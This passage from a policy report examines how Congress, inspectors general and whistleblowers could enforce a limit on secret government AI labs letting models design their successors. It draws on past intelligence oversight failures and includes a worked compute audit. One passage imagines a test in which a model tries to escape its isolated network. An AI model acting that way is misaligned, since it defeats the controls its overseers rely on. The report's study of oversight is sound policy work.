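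This duty might not cover the laboratory. If the NSA trained a model to break codes, that would almost certainly be an intelligence activity. A defense laboratory could describe the same training as military research and report it to the Armed Services Committees instead. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes this problem in space programs, where "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs "impede oversight". The committee values the one-time briefings it has received on selected military programs, but it gets them with the defense committees' endorsement, not routinely.

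Covert action has stricter rules. The president must issue a finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will take part and disclose whether outsiders will help fund or carry out the operation. It can't approve an operation after the fact or authorize anything that would violate a statute. The president normally sends the finding to both intelligence committees before the operation begins, and must report any significant change later.

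In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight lawmakers about a finding. This "Gang of Eight" consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the top two members of each intelligence committee. They have usually had to listen without staff or notes. Since 2010 the president has also had to give the other committee members a general description of the finding, and after 180 days must either show it to them or justify the continued restriction. The 140-day training run estimated earlier would be over by then.

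For special access programs, the defense committees rely on annual reports and 30-day notices. Oral briefings on waived programs are a poor way to learn about AI research. A listener can remember that the laboratory is "training a model", but can't check a compute figure afterwards or ask an engineer whether it makes sense.

The budget gives the committees their most regular view of secret programs. *United States Code · Title 50* requires the Director of National Intelligence to send classified budget materials to Congress within five days of the president's budget. The committees then write a classified schedule, which has the force of law, that sets the amounts for each part of the intelligence budget. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2026 explains that agencies may spend according to the schedule,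 subject to procedures for moving money between accounts. The Senate committee's rules allow any senator to ask to read its annex.

The public sees only two intelligence budget totals, one national and one military, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends*. For fiscal year 2026 they were $78.1 billion and $31 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. If the laboratory rented its chips for $100 million, it would spend about 0.1 percent of the combined budget. If it borrowed an agency's chips and paid only for electricity, it would spend about 0.004 percent. A committee that looks for large or fast-growing items would probably miss both expenses.

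The president's staff also heavily influence how agencies spend the money. The Record's *An intelligence budget 'super user' job* reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has taken over hands-on management of the secret spending plans of the CIA, the NSA and other agencies. If the committees used the annex to forbid unpermitted AI research, they would rely on officials like Vought to apply the ban.

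### What a member who objects can do

A member who objects to a program they are briefed on can complain to the administration. Senator Jay Rockefeller did so in July 2003, after a restricted briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because he couldn't discuss the program with his staff, and said it reminded him of Total Information Awareness. He said he could not evaluate what he had heard because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney." He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected. The surveillance continued, and the public learned of it from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

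Members of the full committee have more options, including questioning officials, requesting documents, and trying to persuade a majority to issue a subpoena or restrict the money in the annex. A senator can also delay the president's nominees. But a minority can't always force a vote. On May 20, 2026, the Senate committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that two of Senator Ron Wyden's amendments to the classified annex had missed the deadline. Wyden appealed, and the committee set the appeal aside by 9 votes to 8, according to its report. The public can't know what the amendments would have done.

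Wyden then voted against the bill. Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026) reproduces his published reasons. One is that the bill would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who advise on whether secret activities are legal. A senator who suspected that an agency was misreading a research limit could question the agency's nominee about it, so ending confirmation would remove one of the few chances to get an answer on the record.

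Legislators struggle to give useful public warnings when the facts are secret. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. Two years later Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, which showed that Wyden had been right. His warning had little effect until that leak, and Congress ended the program in 2015.

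The Senate intelligence committee can legally vote to disclose classified information, and if the president objects in writing, the full Senate can decide whether to release it. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to overrule a president. A member could instead read the information aloud on the floor. The constitutional protection for legislative speech would probably prevent prosecution, but colleagues could still punish the member or remove them from the committee.

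A majority in both chambers of Congress can cut off a secret program's funding. In December 1975 the Senate voted 54 to 22 to end covert aid to armed factions in Angola, and the House agreed the next month. The votes stopped an operation that was still under way, as enforcing a research limit would require. But members could debate it openly because newspapers had already exposed it. Opponents of an AI laboratory that was still secret would have to persuade colleagues without telling most of them what the vote was about.

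### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had a committee with much of the knowledge and power that most overseers lack, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It was created in 1946 and had nine members from each chamber. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons and later regulated civilian reactors, had to keep the committee fully and currently informed. It was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could send bills to both chambers. It had its own cleared staff, and some members served for decades and came to know the subject better than the commissioners did.

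The joint committee's expertise sometimes made weapons safer. In late 1960, members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with very little to prevent someone from taking off with one. The committee reported this to President Kennedy in early 1961, and in 1962 he ordered electronic locks for nuclear weapons in NATO's European forces. The members might never have learned of the problem from a general briefing in Washington. They had to see the aircraft, and it helped to bring someone who knew how the bombs worked.

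The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was mostly an advocate for building more weapons and reactors. After the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949, the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers. Committee members later supported nuclear submarines and civilian power, often more eagerly than the officials they oversaw. By the 1970s, critics argued that neither the commission nor the joint committee could promote nuclear power and judge its safety at the same time. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

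The joint committee may have just reflected what most of Congress wanted during the Cold War, but its design probably made the problem worse. Members who cared about atomic energy sought seats on it, built their reputations there, and relied on information from the people whose budgets they approved. The same could easily happen with AI, since a member with a large data center in their state or district has an obvious reason to join an AI committee.

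A research limit needs overseers who are willing to refuse a promising project. Legislatures could encourage this by keeping the committee that checks permits separate from the ones that fund AI development. But the permit committee would then lack control of the money, which was a large part of the joint committee's strength.

### The Church Committee

Oversight of the CIA was much weaker than oversight of atomic energy for the agency's first quarter-century. A few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees handled it informally, and some preferred not to know the details. This changed after the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate set up an investigation the next month under Senator Frank Church of Idaho.

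The Church Committee interviewed about 800 people and examined some 110,000 documents. It reported on CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders, the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr., and an NSA program that had copied Americans' international telegrams for decades.

The Church Committee's first public hearing, in September 1975, concerned a violation similar to the hypothetical laboratory's. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and toxins in 1970, and had ordered existing stocks destroyed. But a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. The agency found it in 1975, during the investigations, and its leaders said they hadn't known about it. One laboratory had therefore violated a presidential order for five years, apparently without any senior official deciding to disobey it.

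The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. These committees gave Congress a permanent staff with security clearances and regular attention from the agencies. The original inquiry's archived records become eligible for public release only in October 2026, after a declassification review, and the Senate Intelligence Committee has told the CIA to prioritize them.

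### The CIA interrogation program

The permanent committees' hardest known test began in August 2002, when the CIA started using methods such as waterboarding and prolonged sleep deprivation on suspected terrorists in secret prisons. The agency did not brief even the leaders of the two intelligence committees until September.

| Date | What Congress learned or did |
|---|---|
| September 2002 | The CIA briefed Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi of the House committee, then Bob Graham and Richard Shelby of the Senate committee |
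| February 2003 | The CIA briefed the committees' new leadership; Jane Harman, the top House Democrat, wrote to ask whether the president had approved the methods and to warn against destroying videotapes |
| November 2005 | The Senate rejected an independent commission on detainee treatment; the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day |
| December 2005 | Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees |
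| September 2006 | The CIA briefed the full Senate committee, on the day President Bush publicly confirmed the program |

By the time of the full briefing, 117 of the program's 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. The participants still disagree about what the agency told the leaders in 2002. Pelosi said officials had described waterboarding as legal but hadn't told her they were using it, while Goss said the leaders understood what was happening. A written notice would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

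The private briefings seem to have changed the program very little while it ran. Harman's letter didn't stop the CIA from destroying the tapes. The 2005 law had more effect, since the CIA suspended the harshest methods after it passed. But that law followed news reports about abuse and secret prisons, and in 2007 the agency resumed with a shorter list of approved methods. In 2008 Congress voted to restrict the CIA to the methods in the Army's interrogation manual, but President Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama ended the program in January 2009.

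The Senate committee began its full study in March 2009, approved it in December 2012 and published a summary in December 2014. The study is more than 6,700 pages long and draws on over six million pages of CIA records. It cost about $40 million, most of which the CIA spent on a special facility and on contractors who screened the documents before Senate staff could see them. The committee concluded that the CIA's interrogation methods were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The CIA accepted some criticisms but denied that it had systematically misled anyone, and most of the committee's Republicans rejected the study's main conclusions.

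The committee's staff worked on computers in a CIA facility, which left their files open to interference by the agency. In 2010 the CIA removed more than 900 documents it had already given them. In January 2014 its director, John Brennan, told the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, that CIA staff had searched the committee's part of the network for evidence of how Senate staff had obtained an internal CIA review. The CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access, and Brennan apologized. A board he appointed later recommended no punishment.

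The study is a remarkable record, but it came too late to restrain anything. Enforcing an AI research limit would require similar access during the project, which is harder to get because officials resist outsiders most when a program is active. It would also help if overseers kept their copies of the laboratory's logs on computers the laboratory doesn't run.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee had similar trouble when it investigated British involvement in the mistreatment of detainees. It ended the inquiry early and reported in 2018, after the government refused to let it question some of the officers involved. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament, which appoint them from the prime minister's nominees. The prime minister can also remove sensitive material from its reports. The committee generally can't examine current operations unless the prime minister agrees,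 and it has no equivalent of the American annex for restricting funds.

A secret British AI training project would probably face little scrutiny from Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee while it was under way. The committee also concentrates on intelligence, so a laboratory in another part of the Ministry of Defence might fall entirely outside its remit. American committees have much more formal power, mostly because they can attach conditions to the budget.

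### The intelligence bills for fiscal year 2027

The House Intelligence Committee is trying to make those budget powers more effective after an alleged fraud at the CIA. David Rush, a former senior official, is accused of stealing more than $40 million by inventing a special access program, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official stole $40 million in gold by making fake spy program* (2026). A fake program is different from a real one that hides its purpose, but if the allegations are true, even officials with high clearances had trouble checking whether a secret program existed.

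In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would prohibit the intelligence agencies from concealing financial information from the two intelligence committees. The bill calls the amount of intelligence money missing from the agencies' budget documents "significant" and would require a complete cost for "each program, project, and activity" in the National Intelligence Program. The agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, but only one has passed a financial audit without reservations, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

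The cost rule could help a committee find the laboratory if it belonged to the NSA. It would help less with the hypothetical defense laboratory, whose money may be in the military research budget instead of the National Intelligence Program. Even with a complete cost, a committee would learn little about who is doing the research. To detect a breach, the committees would need chip-hours for each project as well as dollars.

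The House bill would also increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber work, and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies. That officer would lead strategies for adopting AI, according to Federal News Network, so the same person seems unlikely to enforce a limit on it. The bill would also give the intelligence inspector general new powers.

The Senate's version would require more reporting on AI itself. Under Section 705, the Director of National Intelligence would have to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before an agency deploys it. Like S. 4656, this requirement is triggered by deployment, so a model that never leaves the laboratory might never be reported. Another section would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the government licenses exports of AI technology. The Senate Intelligence Committee justified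 this partly on the grounds that a bad export decision is hard to reverse. The same argument could apply to training a successor model, and the bill could easily also require 90 days' notice before an agency gives an AI system control of its own research.

Neither bill had become law by the latest accounts. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved S. 4615 in May by 14 votes to 3. The House Intelligence Committee approved its version, H.R. 9624, on July 20, and ExecutiveGov still described it as a committee-approved bill in November. Congress often attaches the intelligence bill to the annual defense act, as it did for fiscal year 2026, but the 2027 defense act is also uncertain. According to The Legal 500, Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, once they take control in January.

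The committees could also question the laboratory's contractors. But President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and work with it on those requests, according to a news summary alongside Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Add Restrictions And Reporting Requirement To Battleship, Reject Cut*. If a committee asked a contractor about a secret project, the administration could therefore learn of the inquiry before the committee got an answer.

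### Proposals for new committees and a new statute

Ashley Deeks, who described the double black box, proposes in Just Security that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a statute modeled on covert action law. If Congress can't agree on such a statute, she wants it to at least require reports on how agencies use AI. She points to the reports already required on offensive cyber operations and the use of force, some of which are due within 48 hours.

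Covert action law has features that suit a research limit. It requires a named person to take responsibility in writing, and the president can't use a finding to set aside a statute. Its rule on significant changes could also help with projects that become automated gradually, the problem behind Patel's objection. Congress could specify that a significant change occurs when staff let a model choose experiments or launch training runs. The disadvantage is that Congress would also be copying the Gang of Eight exception, unless it left that out.

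Deeks also suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security. The committee would serve partly as an in-house think tank, as the Office of Technology Assessment did until Congress closed it in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild that office. The office examined secret military technology, and in 1988 it concluded that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defense might well fail catastrophically in its first real battle. The Pentagon disagreed, but Congress at least had an independent technical judgment to compare with the Pentagon's.

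In late 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the proposal most closely related to research limits. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a joint select committee to address the danger of automated AI research and development. The think tank considers this danger urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Congress creates select committees for particular purposes, often for a limited time.

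A new committee could oversee classified programs only if the measure creating it gave it jurisdiction over government developers. It would also need subpoena power, cleared staff and access to special access programs. Without these, it could hold valuable hearings on OpenAI but could still learn nothing about a classified government laboratory. The existing committees might resist sharing their access, and the executive branch could argue that it had already briefed the appropriate legislators.

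Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján also asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan AI select committee, Gallego on September 9 and Luján on September 24. Luján's committee would hold hearings and "complement, not displace," existing committees, but his letter did not detail its jurisdiction (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). House Democrats were also considering one if they won the chamber, and they have since won it. But earlier AI working groups and committees produced little beyond basic proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

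### A finding for the hypothetical laboratory

Suppose Congress has passed Deeks's statute, along with the research limit proposed earlier and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The president wants the defense laboratory to build its successor model without a permit or waiver, because the department's lawyers think it needs neither. The finding might read as follows:

1. **Purpose.** The project will give commanders faster analysis and keep pace with foreign AI programs. It is important to national security.
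2. **Participants.** A defense laboratory will carry out the project. One company will supply a starting model and another will operate the data center.
3. **Activity.** The laboratory will adapt the starting model and use AI tools to make training more efficient.
4. **Limits.** Every training run will stay below 10²⁶ operations, and laboratory staff will authorize each run.
5. **Legality.** The general counsel has determined that the project complies with all applicable statutes.

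The committees would also learn from the notice that the laboratory will use 10,000 existing chips for four 45-day runs on an isolated network, that electricity will cost about $5 million, and that nobody plans to deploy the model.

A committee of lawyers and former officials might find this reassuring because it names the participants, cites the legal threshold and keeps people in charge. The members would probably ask about leaks, rivals and cost, and get good answers.

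Someone who knows how models are trained would first calculate the project's total compute. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second, one 45-day run takes about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. The general counsel has checked each run separately, but the proposed limit counts all the runs in a project plus the compute that went into the starting model. The four runs together take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the starting model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the total is about 2.8 × 10²⁶, nearly three times the threshold.

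The limit applies only if an AI system chooses and runs the experiments, so compute alone doesn't prove a breach. The phrase "use AI tools to make training more efficient" could describe an assistant that fixes code or a system that designs the successor. The promise that staff will authorize each run is also ambiguous, since it may cover only the four large runs and not the thousands of small experiments that determine what goes into them.

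| In the notice | What a technical staffer would request |
|---|---|
| Each run stays below 10²⁶ operations | Total chip-hours for the project, and the compute used to train the starting model |
| AI tools make training more efficient | A list of what the tools may do without asking, including whether they can launch runs |
| Staff authorize each run | Records of every experiment, who proposed it, and how many proposals staff rejected |
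| Nobody plans to deploy the model | Test results showing how well it can do AI research itself |

None of these requests would reveal the training method, but they require a staff member with the right clearance. If the president sent the finding only to the Gang of Eight, that person might never see it. Deeks's statute could guarantee each party at least one cleared technical adviser in every restricted briefing, which is only slightly less than Rockefeller asked for in 2003.

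The timing of the notice would also matter, because the whole project takes 180 days and the committees would need unusually broad agreement to pass a new law stopping it in that time. Under the proposed limit they wouldn't need a new law, because spending on unpermitted work would already be illegal. A committee chair could write to the officials who certify the laboratory's payments and ask for the permit number.

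## Inspectors general and whistleblowers in secret agencies

An inspector general can check the laboratory's permit records, while a committee chair who asks for the permit number has to trust the reply. Congress has created 70 inspector general offices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The ones that matter most for secret AI research oversee the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence agencies as a group.

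### What an inspector can do

The inspector general for the intelligence community has direct access to all records of programs under the Director of National Intelligence and may question any employee or contractor. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, a high classification alone is not enough reason to refuse access. People who won't cooperate can lose their jobs or contracts, but the Director imposes that penalty, not the inspector general. The inspector general can also put witnesses under oath and subpoena documents from companies, but not from government agencies. If an agency withholds an important document and all other options have failed, the inspector general must tell the congressional intelligence committees immediately.

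The Defense Department's inspector general can also subpoena testimony from people outside the federal government, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. That could matter for the hypothetical laboratory, because a former engineer at the company that supplied the model might know how the laboratory planned to use it. The company that runs the data center would have to hand over its power records.

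No inspector can order a program to stop. When Congress designed the job in the 1970s, it followed a House committee's recommendation for an official with "no program operating responsibilities", so that inspectors wouldn't have to audit their own decisions. Inspectors can recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to the attorney general. They also send Congress routine reports twice a year. They report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems immediately to the agency's head, who has seven days to send the report to Congress. The public may see none of these reports, because the CIA and intelligence community inspectors have no explicit duty to publish them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

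### When an agency's head can block an inquiry

The 1978 law on inspectors general, reproduced in HUD OIG's *IG Act*, generally bars an agency's head from preventing an inspector general's audit, investigation or subpoena. But GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) lists six agency heads who may do so for certain reasons, plus the CIA's director. The list includes the Secretary of Defense but not the Secretary of Energy. In 2010 Congress gave similar powers to the Director of National Intelligence over the new intelligence community inspector general, and to the Secretary of Defense over the NSA's inspector general.

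| Inspector general | Who can block an inquiry | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Secretary of Defense | The inspector's notice within 30 days, then the Secretary's reasons within another 30 |
| Energy | Nobody, under the general rule | Not applicable |
| CIA | CIA director | The director's reasons within 7 days |
| NSA | Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary's reasons within 7 days |
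| Intelligence community | Director of National Intelligence | The Director's reasons within 7 days |

The CIA's director and the Director of National Intelligence may block an inquiry only to protect "vital national security interests". The Secretary of Defense has more freedom to block the department's inspector general. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the Secretary controls any audit that needs information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. These categories would cover almost everything in the hypothetical laboratory. The Secretary may stop such an audit or deny the inspector general access to the information.

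If the laboratory belonged to the Energy Department, the department's inspector general could investigate over the Secretary's objection. Jay Clayton, however, could block the intelligence community inspector general's inquiry into an intelligence laboratory. He also leads the Super Intelligence Force, so he might have to decide whether to allow an inquiry into work that his own task force favors.

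### The CIA review of 2004

The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, began reviewing the agency's interrogation program in January 2003, after the head of its clandestine service reported a detainee's death and the use of unauthorized methods. Helgerson's staff interviewed more than 100 people and collected over 38,000 pages of documents. The report, dated May 7, 2004, found that interrogators had waterboarded one prisoner at least 83 times and another 183 times, and had threatened a third with a handgun and a power drill. It found no evidence that the plots the program uncovered were imminent.

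Helgerson could compare the interrogations with a written standard, because in August 2002 Justice Department lawyers had approved a list of methods and described how the CIA would carry out each one. He found that interrogators poured far more water than the lawyers had described, and that the handgun and drill weren't on the list. Without that document he could still have called the treatment cruel, but he would have had more trouble showing that anyone had exceeded their authority.

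The report led George Tenet, the CIA's director, to suspend the harshest methods within weeks, pending a new legal and policy review. But the CIA soon got permission to resume them in individual cases, and in May 2005 Justice Department lawyers approved the methods again. In 2007 Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office, and Helgerson later accepted new controls on how it worked. The public did not see most of the report until August 2009.

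The review was also too slow to prevent the worst of what it found. Interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in March 2003, two months after Helgerson's staff began work, and Helgerson had no power to make the interrogators wait for his findings.

### The surveillance program that began in 2001

President Bush authorized the NSA's warrantless surveillance program on October 4, 2001, but the NSA's inspector general didn't learn of it until August 2002. A legal right to see every record doesn't help an inspector who doesn't know which records to request. Even after Joel Brenner, the inspector general, knew about the program, he couldn't see all of it. When he and an NSA lawyer asked in late 2003 to read the Justice Department's legal opinion, Vice President Cheney's lawyer refused, as the journalist Barton Gellman reported in *Angler* (2008).

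In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the Defense and Justice Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review the program together. They interviewed about 200 people and published an unclassified report on July 10, 2009. They found that one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, had written the early legal opinions, and that his successors had found serious errors of fact and law in them. The Justice Department's inspector general called this reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". Most of the intelligence officials the inspectors interviewed had trouble naming specific cases in which the program had contributed to a counterterrorism success.

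Yoo, Tenet and three other former officials refused interviews, and the inspectors couldn't compel them. Congress gave the Defense Department's inspector the power to subpoena witnesses that October, but the other four offices didn't get it.

The report appeared nearly eight years after the program began. A research limit should therefore require an agency to tell its inspector general about a covered project before the first run starts. It should also require the agency to give the inspector general the legal opinion the laboratory relies on, because Brenner's experience suggests that access to the program alone isn't enough.

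### The complaint that didn't reach Congress

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Atkinson found the complaint credible and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on August 26. By law, Maguire had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

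Maguire consulted the Justice Department, which concluded that the complaint wasn't an "urgent concern" because it didn't involve an intelligence activity under the Director's authority, so he withheld it. On September 9 Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, but not what was in it. After two weeks of public pressure, the committees received the complaint on September 25. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. In April Trump told Congress that he was removing Atkinson, and put him on leave immediately instead of letting him work through the 30-day notice period.

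Congress changed the law in 2022 to prevent several of these moves. The U.S. Code now gives the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. The problem no longer has to fall within the Director's responsibilities, as long as it involves a federal intelligence activity and national security. The president also can't normally put an inspector on leave during the notice period. But the Director still has to forward the complaint, and the law bars courts from reviewing what the Director or the inspector does with it. If a future Director withheld a complaint, the inspector's best option would probably be to tell the committees that something was missing, as Atkinson did.

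### The dismissals of January 2025

Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department and those of all but two cabinet departments, according to AccessWDUN (2025). Each received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice of a removal, with detailed reasons specific to the case.

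Storch and seven others sued. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, the Justice Department replied that the president may remove inspectors "at any time and with no preconditions", and that the notice requirement is in a separate sentence with "no grammatical connection" to the removal power. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had violated the act, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her finding that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". Trump could have given notice and removed them again a month later.

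Reyes did not decide whether the notice requirement is constitutional or whether the inspectors might be owed something else, such as back pay. According to Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled in a separate dispute over the president's removal power. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

The ruling is discouraging for an inspector considering an inquiry into the laboratory. A president who skips the 30-day notice may have to pay the former official's salary, but the official will be gone before the inquiry ends. The notice period would matter much more if the inspector could use it to keep working on open cases and send the committees the evidence.

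Christopher Fox is now the intelligence community's inspector general. Trump also nominated Peter Thomson for the CIA post and Platte Moring to succeed Storch. A president can lawfully choose inspectors he trusts, and they may still be tough, as with Atkinson, whom Trump himself had nominated.

The House intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would give Fox's office the law enforcement powers that inspectors in the cabinet departments have, such as making arrests and carrying out search warrants. In a statement for a closed meeting in June, Fox argued that an inspector with these powers "could have identified misconduct sooner" in earlier intelligence scandals, according to Federal News Network. That's plausible for fraud, and ExecutiveGov says the change would strengthen investigations of fraud, waste and abuse. It is less convincing for the surveillance program, because the NSA's inspector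 lacked knowledge of the program, which arrest powers would not have provided. The change would also do little to enforce a research limit unless breaking the limit were a crime, and the clause proposed earlier only cuts off money.

### How an employee can report a breach

An inspector general who hasn't heard of a program may learn of it from someone who works on it. An employee of an intelligence agency or of one of its contractors can use the procedure from the 2019 case.

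1. The employee gives the complaint to the inspector general.
2. The inspector has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, and then sends it to the agency's head.
3. The agency's head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

If the inspector doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, but only after telling the agency's head and getting instructions on how to contact the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for providing those instructions. The employee may, however, tell any committee member that they have filed a complaint and when, and that member could then ask what happened to it.

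Under the U.S. Code, a CIA director who would have a conflict of interest in handling a complaint must return it to the agency's inspector general, who then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence. The equivalent procedure for complaints to the intelligence community inspector general has no such exception, so the Director of National Intelligence receives complaints even when they are about the Director.

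The limits on what an employee can report are a bigger problem for AI research. An urgent concern can be a serious violation of law or an executive order, or a serious abuse or deficiency, but not "a difference of opinion concerning public policy". In the agency's view, at least, an engineer who thinks it is reckless to let a model design its successor has such a difference of opinion. If a research limit made that work illegal without a permit, the engineer could report unpermitted work as a violation of law.

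Staff at the hypothetical defense laboratory might not be able to use this procedure, because their work may count as military research rather than an intelligence activity. The general whistleblower law covers Defense Department civilians outside the intelligence agencies. It protects disclosures of classified information to an inspector general, as well as some made directly to Congress if they don't reveal intelligence sources and methods. Separate laws protect military personnel and defense contractors' staff. An employee would need a lawyer to work out which law applies, and it could be hard to find one with access to the program.

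Reprisals against people who use these channels are illegal, but the protection is weakest for security clearances, where employees of secret agencies are most vulnerable. An employee who loses a clearance usually loses the job too, and the courts have been reluctant to review clearance decisions since *Egan*. Federal law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance as punishment for a lawful complaint, but the employee has to appeal within the executive branch.

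Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, cooperated with a Defense Department inspector general's audit of a wasteful NSA surveillance program in the early 2000s. He later gave information to a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with keeping classified documents. They dropped the main charges in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. Although he wasn't prosecuted for talking to the inspector general, colleagues may have thought he was.

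New AI whistleblower laws are mostly meant for company employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who report dangerous security flaws or violations of law in AI development. It is written for private employment, so a federal employee in a secret laboratory would still depend on the older laws. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers, including when they report to federal authorities. An engineer whom such a developer sends to the laboratory might qualify, but a state law can't authorize anyone to give classified information to California's attorney general, so the engineer would still need to report to a cleared federal recipient.

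A research limit could solve part of this problem by naming an office to receive whistleblowers' reports. For example, it could let anyone who works on a covered project, whoever employs them, report a run that lacks a permit to the permit office, and treat the report as a protected disclosure at every level of classification.

### What inspectors have found about AI

Inspectors general have examined military and intelligence AI, but their public work hasn't covered automated AI research. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general audited how the department governed its AI projects and protected their data. The inspector general found that the department's AI center still had to finish a governance framework, and that some military organizations and contractors hadn't consistently used basic security controls such as strong passwords. In 2022 the same office reviewed contracts for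 Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze drone footage, and recommended that the team better document how it managed them. The Defense Department and NSA inspectors general also jointly evaluated the NSA's use of AI, but most of that work is secret.

Audits of security and contracts are useful. A weak password at an AI laboratory is a serious finding, because a stolen model could give a rival years of work. But an auditor could check every password and contract without learning whether a person or a model chose the experiments. The Congressional Research Service expects inspectors general to face growing demand for reviews of technical programs and for more complex analytical methods. An office that wanted to audit such a laboratory would need engineers who can read training logs, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

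### An inspector at the hypothetical laboratory

The Defense Department's inspector could visit the laboratory today, watch an AI system design its own replacement, and still find that the project complies with every rule that applies to it. The laboratory has a valid license for the model, its network is isolated, and it bought its chips with money that Congress provided for computing. Staff have recorded which AI tools they used, as the Pentagon's new software guidance requires.

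The inspector could object even if no one had broken a rule, because inspectors may also look into mismanagement and a "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety". A test in which the model tried to escape its network might meet that standard, but a general worry about runaway progress probably wouldn't be specific enough. In either case the inspector could only recommend a change, and the laboratory's director could reply that the Secretary has told everyone to move faster.

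The proposed research limit would give the inspector a definite threshold to check. An auditor with the chip logs could work out in an afternoon that the four 45-day runs in the earlier example, together with the starting model, exceeded it. The auditor could then ask to see the permit.

The Secretary could still block the audit. If an engineer complained on day 10 of the first run and the Secretary stopped the inquiry on day 24, the inspector would have until day 54 to notify Congress. Congress might not receive the Secretary's reasons until day 84, when the first run would be over and the second nearly finished. If the same inquiry were stopped on day 24 at the CIA, Congress would have the reasons by day 31.

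Congress could shorten the Defense Department's deadlines to match the CIA's. It could also suspend a project's permit automatically whenever the Secretary blocks an inquiry into it. The Secretary could still keep an inspector away from a sensitive source or operation, but the laboratory would have to stop training until the Secretary let the inspector back in. An agency might accept that delay if it believed its secrets were at stake, but if it mainly wanted to finish the run, it would have a reason to let the inspector continue.

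## Independent review boards with security clearances

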